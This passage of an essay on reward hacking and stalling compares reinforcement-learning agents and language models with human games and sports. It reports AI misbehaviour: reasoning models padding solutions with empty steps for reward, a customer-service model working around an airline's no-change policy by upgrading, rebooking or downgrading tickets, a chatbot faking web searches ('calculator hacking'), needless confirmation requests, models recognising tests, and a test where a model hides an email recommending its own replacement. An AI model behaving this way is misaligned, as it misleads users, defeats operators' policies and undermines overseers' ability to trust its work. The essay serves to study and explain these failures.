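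The same bias can help when the task is to keep going. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to move without falling over. Kostrikov and colleagues gave it an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the robot earned the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from an expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score. Prolonging the episode is a large part of Hopper's task, whereas the robot arm prolonged its episodes by not doing its task.

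### Navigation agents that kept leaving the goal

In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) found a loop in a reward that other researchers had used with some success. The agent had to find the place in a building where someone had taken a photograph and stop within a metre of it. The reward also encouraged the agent to face the right way. Within a metre of the place, it gained reward for turning towards the goal and lost reward for turning away. Farther out, turning had no effect on the reward.

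Agents learned to enter the circle, turn towards the goal, leave, turn back around without penalty, and re-enter. A half-turn towards the goal earned about 3.1 points, while stopping in the right place and facing the right way earned 10. A few rounds could therefore earn more than finishing, and each episode allowed up to 1,000 steps.

Yadav and colleagues changed only the reward for turning. They treated the agent as facing directly away from the goal whenever it was outside the circle, so it lost all the reward it had gained from turning as soon as it left. The new reward was potential-based, or very nearly so, and the agents stopped going in and out of the circle.

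With their largest network, the success rate rose from 76.5 to 82.0 percent. A second measure, which also accounts for how direct the route was, rose from 44.1 to 58.7. These figures probably understate the benefit, because Yadav and colleagues report each agent's results from the point in training when its success rate was highest. The agent with the faulty reward did much worse after it discovered the loop, about 300 million steps into training.

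With a smaller network, the repair made routes more direct but barely changed the success rate, which went from 60.6 to 59.9 percent. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the loop because it shows up only in larger experiments. If so, a reward can look sound while the agents are too weak to exploit it.

### Close calls instead of collisions

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated factory worker to collide with a mobile robot, to expose flaws in the robot's control system. A collision earned 100 to 200 points. To guide the worker towards one, the researchers also gave up to 1 point per step for being close to the robot while it was moving.

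The worker learned to walk in front of the robot, trigger its emergency stop, step back so it would restart, and repeat this until time ran out. The researchers tried ending an episode when the worker stayed too long in the area covered by the robot's laser scanner, but this reduced the problem without eliminating it. They then replaced the sum of the rewards with their maximum, so the worker received a single reward at the end, equal to the highest risk it had created at any moment. Repeating a close call no longer increased the reward.

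They found none of this behaviour in the runs that used the maximum. Those runs also produced more collisions than random behaviour in 24 of 27 comparisons, against 19 for the summed reward, and took 19 to 61 percent less time. However, the change hardly increased the variety of collisions, which also matters in a search for unknown flaws.

Stepping in and out may never have been the best strategy. Huck and colleagues don't give their discount factor, but at the common value of 0.99, a reward of less than 1 per step adds up to less than 100, however long it continues. An immediate collision would be worth more. The worker may have settled for close calls because collisions were hard to cause, just as the Road Runner agent repeated Level 1 because it played Level 2 badly.

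Taking the maximum also suits only tasks where a single event is enough, such as a search for accidents. A Tetris player with this reward would have no reason to clear a second line.

### Fewer loops, but how much more success?

The repairs so far changed what the agent could gain from repeating itself. A more direct approach is to detect repetition and penalize it. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) did this for the opening of Pokémon Red, where agents paced between two tiles to collect small rewards for moving. It added penalties for visiting the same position more than three times, repeating patterns of button presses and returning to places the agent had just left.

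The researchers compared 1,000 episodes before the change with 1,000 after it, and the share with loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 percent. They counted an episode as having a loop if the agent visited one position more than ten times, or if the detector for repeated button presses went off more than 20 times. The penalties targeted much the same behavior. The drop shows that the agents responded to the penalties, but an agent could also avoid being counted by wandering aimlessly without repeating itself.

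The final system left the house in about 65 percent of episodes, reached the tall grass in about 60 percent and won the first battle in about half. Mudireddy and Patibandla don't give these figures for agents without the penalties, so we can't tell whether removing the loops helped with the task.

The same project has better evidence for a different change, giving agents a map of where they had already been. Over 300,000 steps, agents with the map explored 41 percent of the starting town, compared with 12 percent for agents that saw only the screen. Some of the repetition may therefore have come from a lack of memory, which a penalty wouldn't fix.

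*DeLoop* (2026) tested the effect of penalizing a language model for repeating actions during long tasks in which it could keep only a summary of its earlier work. With the shortest summaries, the share of tasks with loops fell from 64.7 to 16.0 percent, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 20.0 to 24.3 percent. Most of the runs that stopped looping must have failed in some other way. The loops weren't necessarily point farming, since a model can also repeat itself because it has lost track of what it has done.

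Penalties can also cause a new kind of stalling. Mudireddy and Patibandla found that large penalties made training collapse, and had to reduce them to about a tenth of their original size. *RLVP* (2026) describes an extreme case in which agents received penalties for breaking rules but no reward for completing the task. Their success rate fell to zero with every random seed. An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so an agent trained this way gains nothing by starting the task.

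## Point farming and loopholes in language models

Language models receive their tasks in words and can usually infer what the user wants, but training with a badly chosen reward can still make them worse at the task. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model, like any other agent, towards whatever gets more reward.

### Points for every line

The simplest reward for a maths problem is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A weak model rarely earns the 1, so it has little to learn from, and the reward can't show which line of a long solution went wrong. Some researchers therefore add a *process reward model*, a second model that scores each step of the written reasoning. This can speed up training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that training with these scores reached the same accuracy as rewarding only right answers, in about 30 percent of the training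 steps.

Training software normally adds up the scores like any other rewards, so any line that scores above zero raises the total, even if the solution doesn't need it.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with up to 1 point for each step and 5 points for a correct final answer. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula". These lines name the parts of a solution without carrying them out, yet they scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, so six like them would earn more than a correct answer. Later steps were only an emoji or a single word such as "nothing". The whole response earned about 146 points.

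The scoring model rated these lines as poor, giving the emoji only 0.20 and "nothing" 0.13. But even poor scores were positive, and the response could always have another line.

The earlier lines probably scored high because of how Gao and colleagues labelled the scoring model's training data. For each step, another model tried eight times to finish the solution from that point, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A line like "Understand pattern" wouldn't prevent those attempts from succeeding, so it would count as correct.

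Before training, the model solved 24.9 percent of the problems in MATH, a standard test. Rewarding only right answers raised this to 30.6 percent. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2 percent after one pass through the training data and kept falling.

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. One subtracts a threshold from every step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so most steps get zero and bad steps get a negative score. The other gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The scores then cancel along the solution, much as they do in potential-based shaping, and the total is the first step's score regardless of how many steps follow. A constant penalty per step was less reliable. When the researchers padded correct solutions with nonsense or repeated steps, the padded versions could still score higher, as one would expect whenever a step's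 score exceeds the penalty.

With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.4 percent, less than one percentage point higher than with rewards for answers alone. On the strongest model they trained, accuracy rose from 83.30 to 83.38 percent. The repairs stopped the farming but gave little evidence that step scores were worth using.

### Only as good as the worst step

Cheng and colleagues blamed the practice of adding up the step scores. They instead scored each response by its lowest-scoring step, so padding it with extra lines can't raise the score. This suits maths, where one wrong step can ruin a solution, much as using the maximum suited Huck and colleagues' search for a single collision.

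The scoring model in this experiment learned from human judgements of each step and gave wrong steps negative scores, but training on the sum of the scores still failed. In one example, the response had three steps of preparation followed by six steps of solution, some of them wrong. This training made the preparation more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely. A model can satisfy both pressures by only preparing, and Cheng and colleagues saw this happen. The model farms points from the preparation and stalls to avoid the risk of losing points by attempting the problem.

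With summed scores, training a maths model with 7 billion parameters collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average on five maths tests had fallen to about 30 percent, from 39.5 percent before training. With the minimum score instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The researchers report that the average rose to 49.3 percent, but the five scores they list average 48.3 percent, the same as they got by rewarding only right answers.

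Using the minimum step score also failed. At training step 270, the model started to answer problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The scoring model processes text from left to right, so it gave the pleasantry a high score without any sign that no solution would follow. Using the minimum may also have favored short replies, since each additional solution step could lower the score. The same failure occurred in every run that relied on step scores alone.

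Known answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems were enough to prevent it, and the average rose to 53.3 percent. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the five tests, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent.

Training with the combination could still fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores for another model, training collapsed at step 365, after long, highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check. Counting such responses as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the researchers' measure of repetition missed.

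The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists both padding and near-empty answers as ways that maths models exploit their scorers without getting more answers right.

### Progress, paid once or repeatedly

Chen and colleagues, who proved the theorem about loop-neutral rewards, also tested how such rewards affect training. They trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on long visual tasks. At every step, the first version earned points equal to its total progress so far, the second earned points only for the change in progress, and the third earned nothing for progress and only lost points for errors. A task counted as complete only if the model achieved every subgoal with proper evidence.

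| Reward for progress | Completed, 500 test tasks | Completed, 200 further tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Total so far, at every step | 22.6% | 12.0% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Change only | 25.8% | 15.5% |

Rewarding total progress did slightly worse than not rewarding progress at all, but the difference was six tasks out of 500 and one out of 200, which could easily be chance. The difference between rewarding total progress and rewarding the change in progress was 16 tasks out of 500 (p = 0.011), which is less likely to be chance. That p-value accounts for luck in the choice of tasks but not for luck in training, so a second training run might have given a different result.

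These results agree with the theory, but they measure completion, so they don't show whether any agent stalled to keep collecting reward for earlier progress. The training method suggests another possible explanation, because it strengthens actions according to their immediate reward. Under the first version, an idle action late in a task could be rewarded for progress the agent had already made. Training would then reinforce useless actions even if no agent ever learned stalling as a strategy.

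### Right answers without a derivation

A model rewarded only for its final answer can't farm points from intermediate steps, but the reward also doesn't depend on how it reached that answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that answer hard science questions by guessing a candidate and checking it, although the prompt asks them to solve the problem step by step and show their full reasoning. The correct answer passes the test but doesn't show whether the model could derive the result, which may have been the purpose of the test.

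The paper conjectures that training encourages this, because guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up, and the reward for matching the answer is the same whether the model derived it or found it by a lucky search. The paper explicitly does not claim that training is the cause, since showing that would take an experiment that varied the training reward. It proposes penalizing the process as well as the outcome, which would again require judging the reasoning, with the difficulties that Gao and Cheng ran into.

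Guessing and checking may not even be a failure. It is a valid way to solve an equation, and a user who only needs the answer loses nothing.

### Upgrading a ticket to change it

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic described a loophole that *lowered* its model's score on τ²-bench, a test from the company Sierra. In one part of the test, a model acts as an airline's customer service agent, following a written policy as it deals with simulated customers.

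The policy prohibited changes to basic economy flights. It also stated that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". In the case described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, a customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed two steps:

1. Upgrade the ticket to economy or business, with the customer paying the difference.
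2. Move the flights, which the policy allowed for every ticket above basic economy.

The model began its written reasoning by noting that basic economy flights could not be modified and that the policy was clear about this. It then went through the other options and called the upgrade "a legitimate path within the policy".

The test's expected answer was a refusal, so it scored the solution as a failure. In its announcement, Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and presented it as the kind of creative problem solving that customers had praised, but conceded that clever ways around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The company was more critical in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, where it wrote that the policy was designed to prevent this outcome and that the behaviour showed a gap between following the letter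 and the spirit of instructions.

The system card also describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification". Both loopholes appeared in several versions of the model during development, without anyone asking for them. Anthropic thought empathy led the model to use them. When a simulated customer needed to rebook after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

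The upgrade arguably served the customer well, and the airline collected a higher fare. It is also ordinary advice for human travellers, and NerdWallet's *Basic Economy vs. Main Cabin* suggests upgrading a basic economy ticket to get around a change fee when the upgrade costs less than it saves. But in some cases the model's plan included downgrading the ticket afterwards. This is harder to defend, because the customer ends up with a basic economy ticket on different flights, which the policy ruled out. The model gained no marks by any of this. Whether it was gaming at all depends partly on whether one goes by the customer's purpose or the airline's.

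Anthropic then revised the policy to say explicitly that it was meant to prevent every path to a modification, not just direct ones, and the model stopped using the loopholes. A written instruction could not have corrected the boat in CoastRunners. Anthropic's experiment does not show whether the model had previously misjudged the policy's purpose or had recognized it and followed the wording anyway.

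The low score is weak evidence of bad behaviour. After Anthropic corrected this and several other problems in the airline tasks and their grading, the model's score rose from 70.1 to 87.8 percent, though Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of the loopholes from that of the other problems. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench, an older version of the test, lists 24 of its 50 airline tasks as having known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

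### A browser used as a calculator

The airline's customers were simulated. The best figures for real users come from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, two of which resemble the strategies in games.

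In "calculator hacking", a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. This first appeared with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The model is allowed to use the tool, and the arithmetic may well be right, but the user doesn't get the search the model appears to have done. The pretence makes this worse than the case of the boat, which circled for points in full view.

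Williams and colleagues class this as reward hacking but don't describe the reward that produced it. A training bonus for using the browser would explain the behaviour, since typing in a sum would earn the bonus with much less effort than a search. The browser would then have the same role as the reappearing targets. Their figures show how often the behaviour occurs but can't confirm this explanation.

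The behaviour occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4, or about one reply in 9,000 and one in 2,800. It was rare but still present two releases after it first appeared, and it had become more common.

"Confirmation hacking", in which the model asks for needless confirmation or clarification instead of doing the task, is closer to stalling. The rate fell from 45.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 17.6 with GPT-5.4. Asking a question delays the point at which the model could make a mistake, as pausing does in Tetris, but the study doesn't establish that this is why models ask. Asking is also often right, so the count depends on which questions another model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged needless.

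Small changes in such rates mean little, because for many kinds of misbehaviour the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between models, possibly because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time.

### What deployment adds, and what companies leave out

Williams and colleagues could give a rate, unlike the collectors of game stories, because they sampled conversations without first selecting the ones where something had gone wrong.

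Language models often recognize tests, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently with a customer. Studying real conversations avoids this problem. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether they came from a test, it identified at least 98.9 percent of the records in every group of tests, and labelled only 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests. In tests for reward hacking, its reasoning referred to how people might be checking its work in 76 percent of cases, compared with 0.12 percent in ordinary use.

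Replaying old conversations with a new model can give some warning of problems before release, and OpenAI piloted this check for GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking occurred 1.7 times per 100,000 replies in the replays, but the true rate was about 21 times as high, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviours. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the replay software and the real product. For behaviour that depends on tools, nothing yet fully replaces monitoring the released model.

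The rates exclude business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, software that other companies build on the models, conversations with attached files, and users who don't share their data. Long jobs with many tool calls are common in some of these settings and give a model more opportunities to stall or take a shortcut. The search could also miss a new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

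OpenAI published rates but, for privacy reasons, no conversations, so readers can't judge whether a search was a pretence or a question was needless. The automatic graders also relied on the models' reasoning, which outsiders don't see. Anthropic published the model's reasoning in the airline case but didn't report how often the model used either loophole. Its announcement also used a flattering example, an upgrade that the customer paid for, and left out the downgrade that followed, which appears only in the system card.

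A company that publishes no such account can look better than the two that did. Neither account includes the rewards used in training, so outsiders can't calculate whether the behaviour was the best strategy under those rewards, as they can for a boat on a track of eight cells.

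## How human games and sports treat the same behaviour

People stalled and farmed points in games long before computer programs did. Human games have referees, organisers and spectators, so there is a record of how they treated players who did this.

### Nineteen points to eighteen

In November 1950, the Fort Wayne Pistons played the Minneapolis Lakers, the reigning NBA champions. A team could then hold the ball for as long as it liked, according to KVRR's *74th Anniversary of Lowest-Scoring Game in NBA History* (2024). The Pistons' coach, Murray Mendenhall, told his players to stand and hold the ball because the Lakers couldn't score without it.

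According to Today I Found Out's *The Lowest Scoring Game in NBA History* (2013), the referees yelled at the Pistons to play, and the fans booed and stamped their feet. The Lakers led 13–11 at half-time, then started holding the ball too, and the two teams together scored only 13 more points. According to Stew Thornley's *Minneapolis Lakers*, the Lakers were stalling with a one-point lead in the last minute, until a bad pass gave the Pistons the ball with nine seconds left. The Pistons scored and won 19–18.

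Holding the ball couldn't keep a game from ending, as pausing Tetris does, because the clock kept running. But it effectively shortened the contest, which helps a weaker team. Suppose the stronger side has a 60 percent chance of winning each point, and whoever wins more points wins the match. The weaker side wins about 2 percent of the time over 101 points, but about 32 percent of the time over five.

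The Lakers' coach, John Kundla, said that if this was basketball, he wanted no part of it. Nothing But Nylon also quotes the head of the league, Maurice Podoloff, who complained that both teams had disregarded the interest of the fans. The Pistons still kept their win. The referees could do little except shout, because no rule required anyone to shoot.

Four years later, in 1954, the league gave each team 24 seconds to take a shot, an idea that Dunkest's *Lowest-Scoring NBA Games* credits to Daniel Biasone, the owner of the Syracuse Nationals. Biasone got the number by dividing the 2,880 seconds of a game by 120, roughly the number of shots that two teams took in a game he thought worth watching. A team with a lead can still waste time, but only 24 seconds at a time.

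### When stalling is good defence

In chess, a losing player can sometimes check the opponent's king over and over, so that the opponent never gets time to win. Chess players call this perpetual check and regard it as good defence. Under the rules, either player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Since 2014, the game has ended automatically in a draw when a position occurs for the fifth time, or after 75 such moves by each side.

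In chess, a win is worth 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. A player who draws by repeating moves therefore gains half a point if they would otherwise have lost, and loses half a point if they would otherwise have won. Stalling is still the best strategy in some positions, but it can't go on forever, and everyone knows beforehand that it earns half a point.

The fifty-move rule also turns some winning positions into draws. Computers have found endgames in which the stronger side can force checkmate but needs more than 50 moves. FIDE, the international chess federation, allowed extra moves for some of these endgames for a time, then went back to 50 for all of them.

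Some later versions of Tetris let players stall without pausing. In most modern versions, a piece that has landed can still move for a moment before it locks into place. In *Tetris Worlds* (2001) and several other games, rotating the piece restarted this delay, so a player could keep spinning it and never have to place it.

Some versions of Tetris let players keep a piece from locking by continually moving or rotating it, which critics thought spoiled the game. Henk Rogers, who co-founded the company that licenses Tetris, replied that the feature was intentional. Beginners could give up some scoring time to think about where to put a piece, and experts had no use for it. Many later versions nevertheless lock a piece after 15 moves or rotations.

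### The last rock

In Asteroids, an arcade game that Atari released in 1979, the player's ship shoots drifting rocks, which break into smaller rocks. A new wave of large rocks arrives when the screen is clear. Arcade Blogger's *Atari Asteroids* (2018) describes how Ed Logg, the programmer, watched colleagues play and decided to discourage them from holding their fire. He added flying saucers, including a small one that shot accurately at the player, so that anyone who waited would probably die.

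Logg had added the saucers to make stalling dangerous. Testers complained that the small saucer was unfair because it fired as soon as it appeared, so he made its first shot always miss. Players then discovered that they could leave a rock or two on the screen, wait near the edge and shoot each saucer before it became dangerous. A small saucer was worth 1,000 points, ten times as much as a small rock, and every 10,000 points earned another ship, so stalling became a good way to score.

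This "lurking" resembles the boat's circling in the lagoon, but the human player needed a steady eye and a lot of patience. The Stacks Reader's *Invasion of the Asteroids*, a report from the time, says the best score in Atari's engineering building was around 90,000 when the game came out. Within months, players elsewhere were passing 99,990, the highest score the machine could show. The engineers refused to believe this until a colleague drove them to an arcade to see it happen.

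The reporter called lurking "a weakling's strategy" and compared it to fishing with dynamite. Eugene Lipkin, who had run Atari's arcade division, disliked lurkers too, but he said the discovery had come from a player smart enough to understand the programming. Nobody took away the lurkers' scores. Atari offered arcade owners a replacement chip, which they had good reason to buy because a 22-hour game on one coin earns much less than a series of shorter ones.

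Atari also made a sequel, Asteroids Deluxe, in which saucers could shoot across the edge of the screen. The game was harder for everyone, including players who had never lurked. The reporter, who was addicted to the original, played four games on a prototype without reaching 10,000 points.

### Losing on purpose

At the 2012 London Olympics, four women's badminton pairs tried to lose. The tournament had a group stage before the knockout rounds, and a pair that had already qualified could get a better place in the draw by losing its last group match. BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012) describes two pairs from South Korea, one from China and one from Indonesia making a series of basic errors. The crowd jeered. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Badminton players banished from London Olympics* (2012), the referee in one match showed both pairs a black card, which signals disqualification,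 but later let them play on.

The Badminton World Federation disqualified all eight players the next day. Its statement, *London 2012* (2012), cites two sections of the players' code of conduct. One prohibits "not using one's best efforts to win a match", and the other covers conduct that is clearly abusive or detrimental to the sport. The federation rejected a South Korean appeal. International Business Times' *London Olympics 2012* (2012) reports that teams from Russia, Australia, Canada and South Africa got a reprieve. The International Olympic Committee told Beijing Review (2012) that such behaviour was incompatible with Olympic values.

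Serving into the net just loses the point under the rules of play, but the code of conduct already required players to try to win. This weakens what looks like the best example of a community punishing a legal strategy. The federation had written the intended task into its rules, which the basketball league had not done in 1950.

The pairs also wanted a medal, and losing one match may have been the best way to get it. The organisers had created this incentive with a draw that let a pair predict its next opponent from its place in the group. For the 2016 Olympics, the federation kept the groups but held a second draw for the runners-up after the group matches, which made finishing second on purpose a much less useful way to choose an opponent.

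### Eurisko's fleets

An early AI program put the organisers of a war game in a similar position. In Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest based on the science-fiction game Traveller, each player designs a fleet of spaceships with a budget of a trillion credits. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered a fleet designed with the help of his program Eurisko. The program altered designs, simulated battles between them and drew general lessons from the results.

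Lenat writes in *EURISKO* (1983) that most entrants in 1981 had about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. His fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missiles. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of his ships and five of the opponent's. After four exchanges, he had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

Some of the design exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

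Lenat won the final by threatening to stall. His fleet included a tiny, fast ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. He told his opponent that if his own fleet were losing, he could leave only this ship at the front, withdraw the others for repairs and restart the battle, as many times as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered. Lenat made this threat himself, and he had also sorted through the ideas of his program, Eurisko, every morning. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40 percent.

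He writes that the tournament directors were "chagrined". The win stood, but the rules for 1982 banned repairs. Lenat and Eurisko won again, this time mostly with fast ships that had no armour. Lenat did not enter in 1983. In an interview for Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), he said the organisers had asked him after the second win not to come back, and had told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again.

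The organisers had other reasons to change the rules. A draft in Housman's *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982) reports games that ran for more than 400 turns without a result. It proposes limiting missiles, adding time limits, dropping repairs and giving every ship at least a small chance of being hit. The draft does not mention Eurisko, and it says that "rocks", ships built, like most of Lenat's, from hollowed-out asteroids, had won tournaments in general.

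### What later accounts added

Some of the exaggeration began with Lenat. An abstract of his 1981 report, quoted in the forum discussion *Rules and Game Conventions*, says the win made Eurisko the ranking player in the United States. But Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction, lists three tournaments that year, each with a different winner, and no play-off.

Gladwell (2009) gives a better-known version in *How David Beats Goliath*, in which the ships of 1981 had no defence and no mobility. They were slow, but Lenat wrote in his own paper that Eurisko gave up speed for heavier armour. Gladwell also quotes Lenat as saying that in 1982, damaged ships sank themselves so that they wouldn't slow the fleet down.

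That detail may be true. Lenat's paper doesn't mention it, and a player in Pete's *Eurisko and TCS*, a forum discussion among Traveller fans, says the published rules don't provide for it. But Housman's draft would have let players abandon damaged ships, with the same effect. Nobody seems to have a list of the 1982 fleet that could settle the question.

Lenat called Eurisko's discoveries unrealistic loopholes and said this was not in itself bad, because the goal was to win the tournament. But he treated a loophole in Eurisko itself as a bug and struggled to prevent it. The program rated its ideas for worth, and one of its rules raised its own rating almost to the maximum by adding its name to the discoverers of other valuable ideas. The two exploits were similar in kind, but this one defeated Lenat's own purpose rather than the tournament directors'.

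### The player or the rule?

| Behaviour | What happened to the players | What happened to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the ball, 1950 | Kept the win, drew boos and criticism | 24-second limit from 1954 |
| Repeating moves in chess | Get a draw | Rules fix when the game ends and what it is worth |
| Spinning a Tetris piece | Kept their scores | Many later versions limit it |
| Lurking in Asteroids | Kept their scores, drew scorn | Replacement chip and a harder sequel |
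| Losing badminton matches, 2012 | Disqualified | New draw for 2016 |
| Eurisko's fleets | Kept both wins, then Lenat had to stay away | Repairs banned for 1982 |

Communities often criticise the player and change the rule. Only the badminton players lost their results, and they had broken a written rule of conduct. Lenat's exclusion comes closest to a punishment for legal play, but it applied only to future tournaments, and the evidence for it is his own recollection.

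The Lakers hated the Pistons' stalling but copied it within an hour, because a team that refuses to stall can lose to one that does. Criticizing one team wouldn't have removed that advantage, which is a practical reason to change the rule instead. Many of the complaints also came from people outside the contest, such as fans who had paid to see basketball and arcade owners who were losing money. In chess, a draw by repetition does such people little harm, and the tactic is still allowed and accepted.

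These cases probably exaggerate how often rules change, because stalling tactics that lead to a new rule are more likely to become famous. Football teams protecting a lead still take the ball to the corner flag and shield it there until time runs out. Fans grumble and commentators call it good game management, but the rules haven't changed to prevent it.

### Cheats, triflers and spoilsports

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to hit it with a club because otherwise there would be no game. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits distinguished players from three other kinds of people. A cheat pursues the goal but breaks the rules, and a spoilsport cares about neither the goal nor the rules. A trifler follows the rules but doesn't pursue the goal, like someone who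 makes legal chess moves only to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern.

By this standard, the Pistons and Lenat were playing, because they followed the rules and tried to win. The badminton pairs were triflers in their matches but players in the tournament. The boat in CoastRunners was trifling if the game is a race, but playing if the game is to score points. Suits's categories are useful only once people agree on the goal, which is often what they disagree about.

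Fred D'Agostino argued in "The Ethos of Games" (1981) that a game consists of more than its written rules, because players and officials also share conventions about how to apply them. He called these conventions the game's *ethos*. Basketball's rules restrict physical contact, for example, but players and referees accept quite a lot of it. D'Agostino was mainly explaining why people tolerate some rule-breaking, but the same idea can explain why they object to some behaviour that breaks no rule, as the referees did when they told the Pistons to play.

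Formalists, who hold that the written rules define a game, reply that an ethos only describes how some group happens to play. Groups disagree, as lurkers and their critics did in the same arcades, and a convention can be popular without being fair. A player also can't know in advance which unwritten conventions an official will enforce.

Traveller fans had much the same argument about Eurisko. One said the 1981 fleet should never have qualified, because it violated the principle of the contest, "if not the letter". Another answered that the fleet met the written conditions, and that organisers who close a loophole for the sake of realism invite accusations of bias unless they announced the requirement beforehand. Even some of the fleet's defenders thought that endlessly repairing ships behind one that could not be hit went too far.

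In these cases, people booed and sneered at play that violated the ethos, but they mostly used the rulebook to decide who had won. The formalists have the better argument about whether to take a win away, while D'Agostino's idea better explains why people changed the rules afterwards.

### Doing what someone said

Psychologists have studied loopholes in everyday requests. A child told to "put the tablet down" might lay it on the table and keep watching. The child has done what the parent said but not what the parent wanted, and has avoided openly refusing. In *Loopholes* (2021), Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues surveyed parents and found that children do this often and in many ways, starting at about five or six.

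Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman found in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (2021) that both adults and children think using a loophole has milder consequences than openly refusing. This fits the sports cases, where legal exploits usually brought disapproval and only a breach of the written code brought disqualification. But Parece, Bridgers and colleagues found in *Skirting the Sacred* (2023) that people judge a loophole more harshly when it also involves a moral violation.

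These studies are about *intentional* misunderstandings, in which a person knows what the speaker wants but pretends not to. The boat in CoastRunners received only a score, so it had no request to misunderstand. A language model that reads an airline's policy is closer to the child with the tablet, at least if it has worked out what the policy is for.

A person who uses a loophole can also sometimes pass it off as an honest mistake, because the listener can't always tell the difference. The badminton players might have been able to do this too, since even Olympic players sometimes serve into the net. But with both pairs in a match trying to lose, the errors were so basic and frequent that nobody in the arena thought they were accidental.

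## Gaming, poor reward design or legitimate optimum?

The Badminton World Federation could disqualify players for trying to lose because its code of conduct required them to try to win. The AI steering the boat in CoastRunners was trained to maximize a score and had no similar rule to follow. People who call the boat's circling gaming, poor design or a legitimate optimum are judging it by different standards, and each standard has problems.

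### Gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define gaming as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, which requires neither a bug nor a broken rule. Their everyday example is a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark without learning anything. Schools usually forbid copying, but the definition also covers a student who crams for a test and forgets the material a week later, which schools don't forbid.

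Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, similarly define specification gaming as an action that scores highly on some evaluation but that the developers or users didn't intend. In one test, a language model sorts emails into those the user should read and those to ignore. In one email, a colleague recommends replacing the model with a better assistant. The model may mark any email "ignore", so hiding this one breaks no rule, but the user would presumably want to see it. The researchers also try an email that recommends replacing the user's Slack assistant instead. They count only the difference in how often the model ignores the two kinds of email, so a model that ignores both equally isn't gaming.

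This standard explains why people object to the boat even though it never broke the rules of the game. But the word "gaming" suggests that the agent knew what people wanted and chose not to do it. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents in the NetHack competition did not know that their behaviour was undesirable, and the same is surely true of the boat.

A defender can reply that the definition doesn't mention knowledge, since it compares a result with the designer's intention. This is fair, but it makes "gaming" a milder criticism than it sounds. For example, a thermostat beside a hot lamp can read 20 degrees while the rest of the house freezes, which defeats the designer's intention without any cheating.

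A harder problem is whose intention counts. "Developers or users" covers both the airline that wanted no changes to its cheapest tickets and the customer who wanted to fly two days later. The definition doesn't help when they disagree. Designers may also have no view on a particular behaviour until they see it. OpenAI wanted the boat to race, but probably nobody there had thought about whether it should circle in a lagoon for points.

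### Poor design

OpenAI blamed the reward, titling its account *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. Krakovna and colleagues, who wrote the best-known definition of gaming, also blame the design. They write that gaming comes from misspecifying the task, not from a flaw in the learning algorithm.

Their case is strong. The designer knew the purpose and could change the reward, while the agent was given only the reward. Changing the reward has also often changed the behaviour. The Pokémon agent left the flowers once its programmer raised the threshold for novelty, and the navigation agents stopped leaving the goal once they lost reward for doing so.

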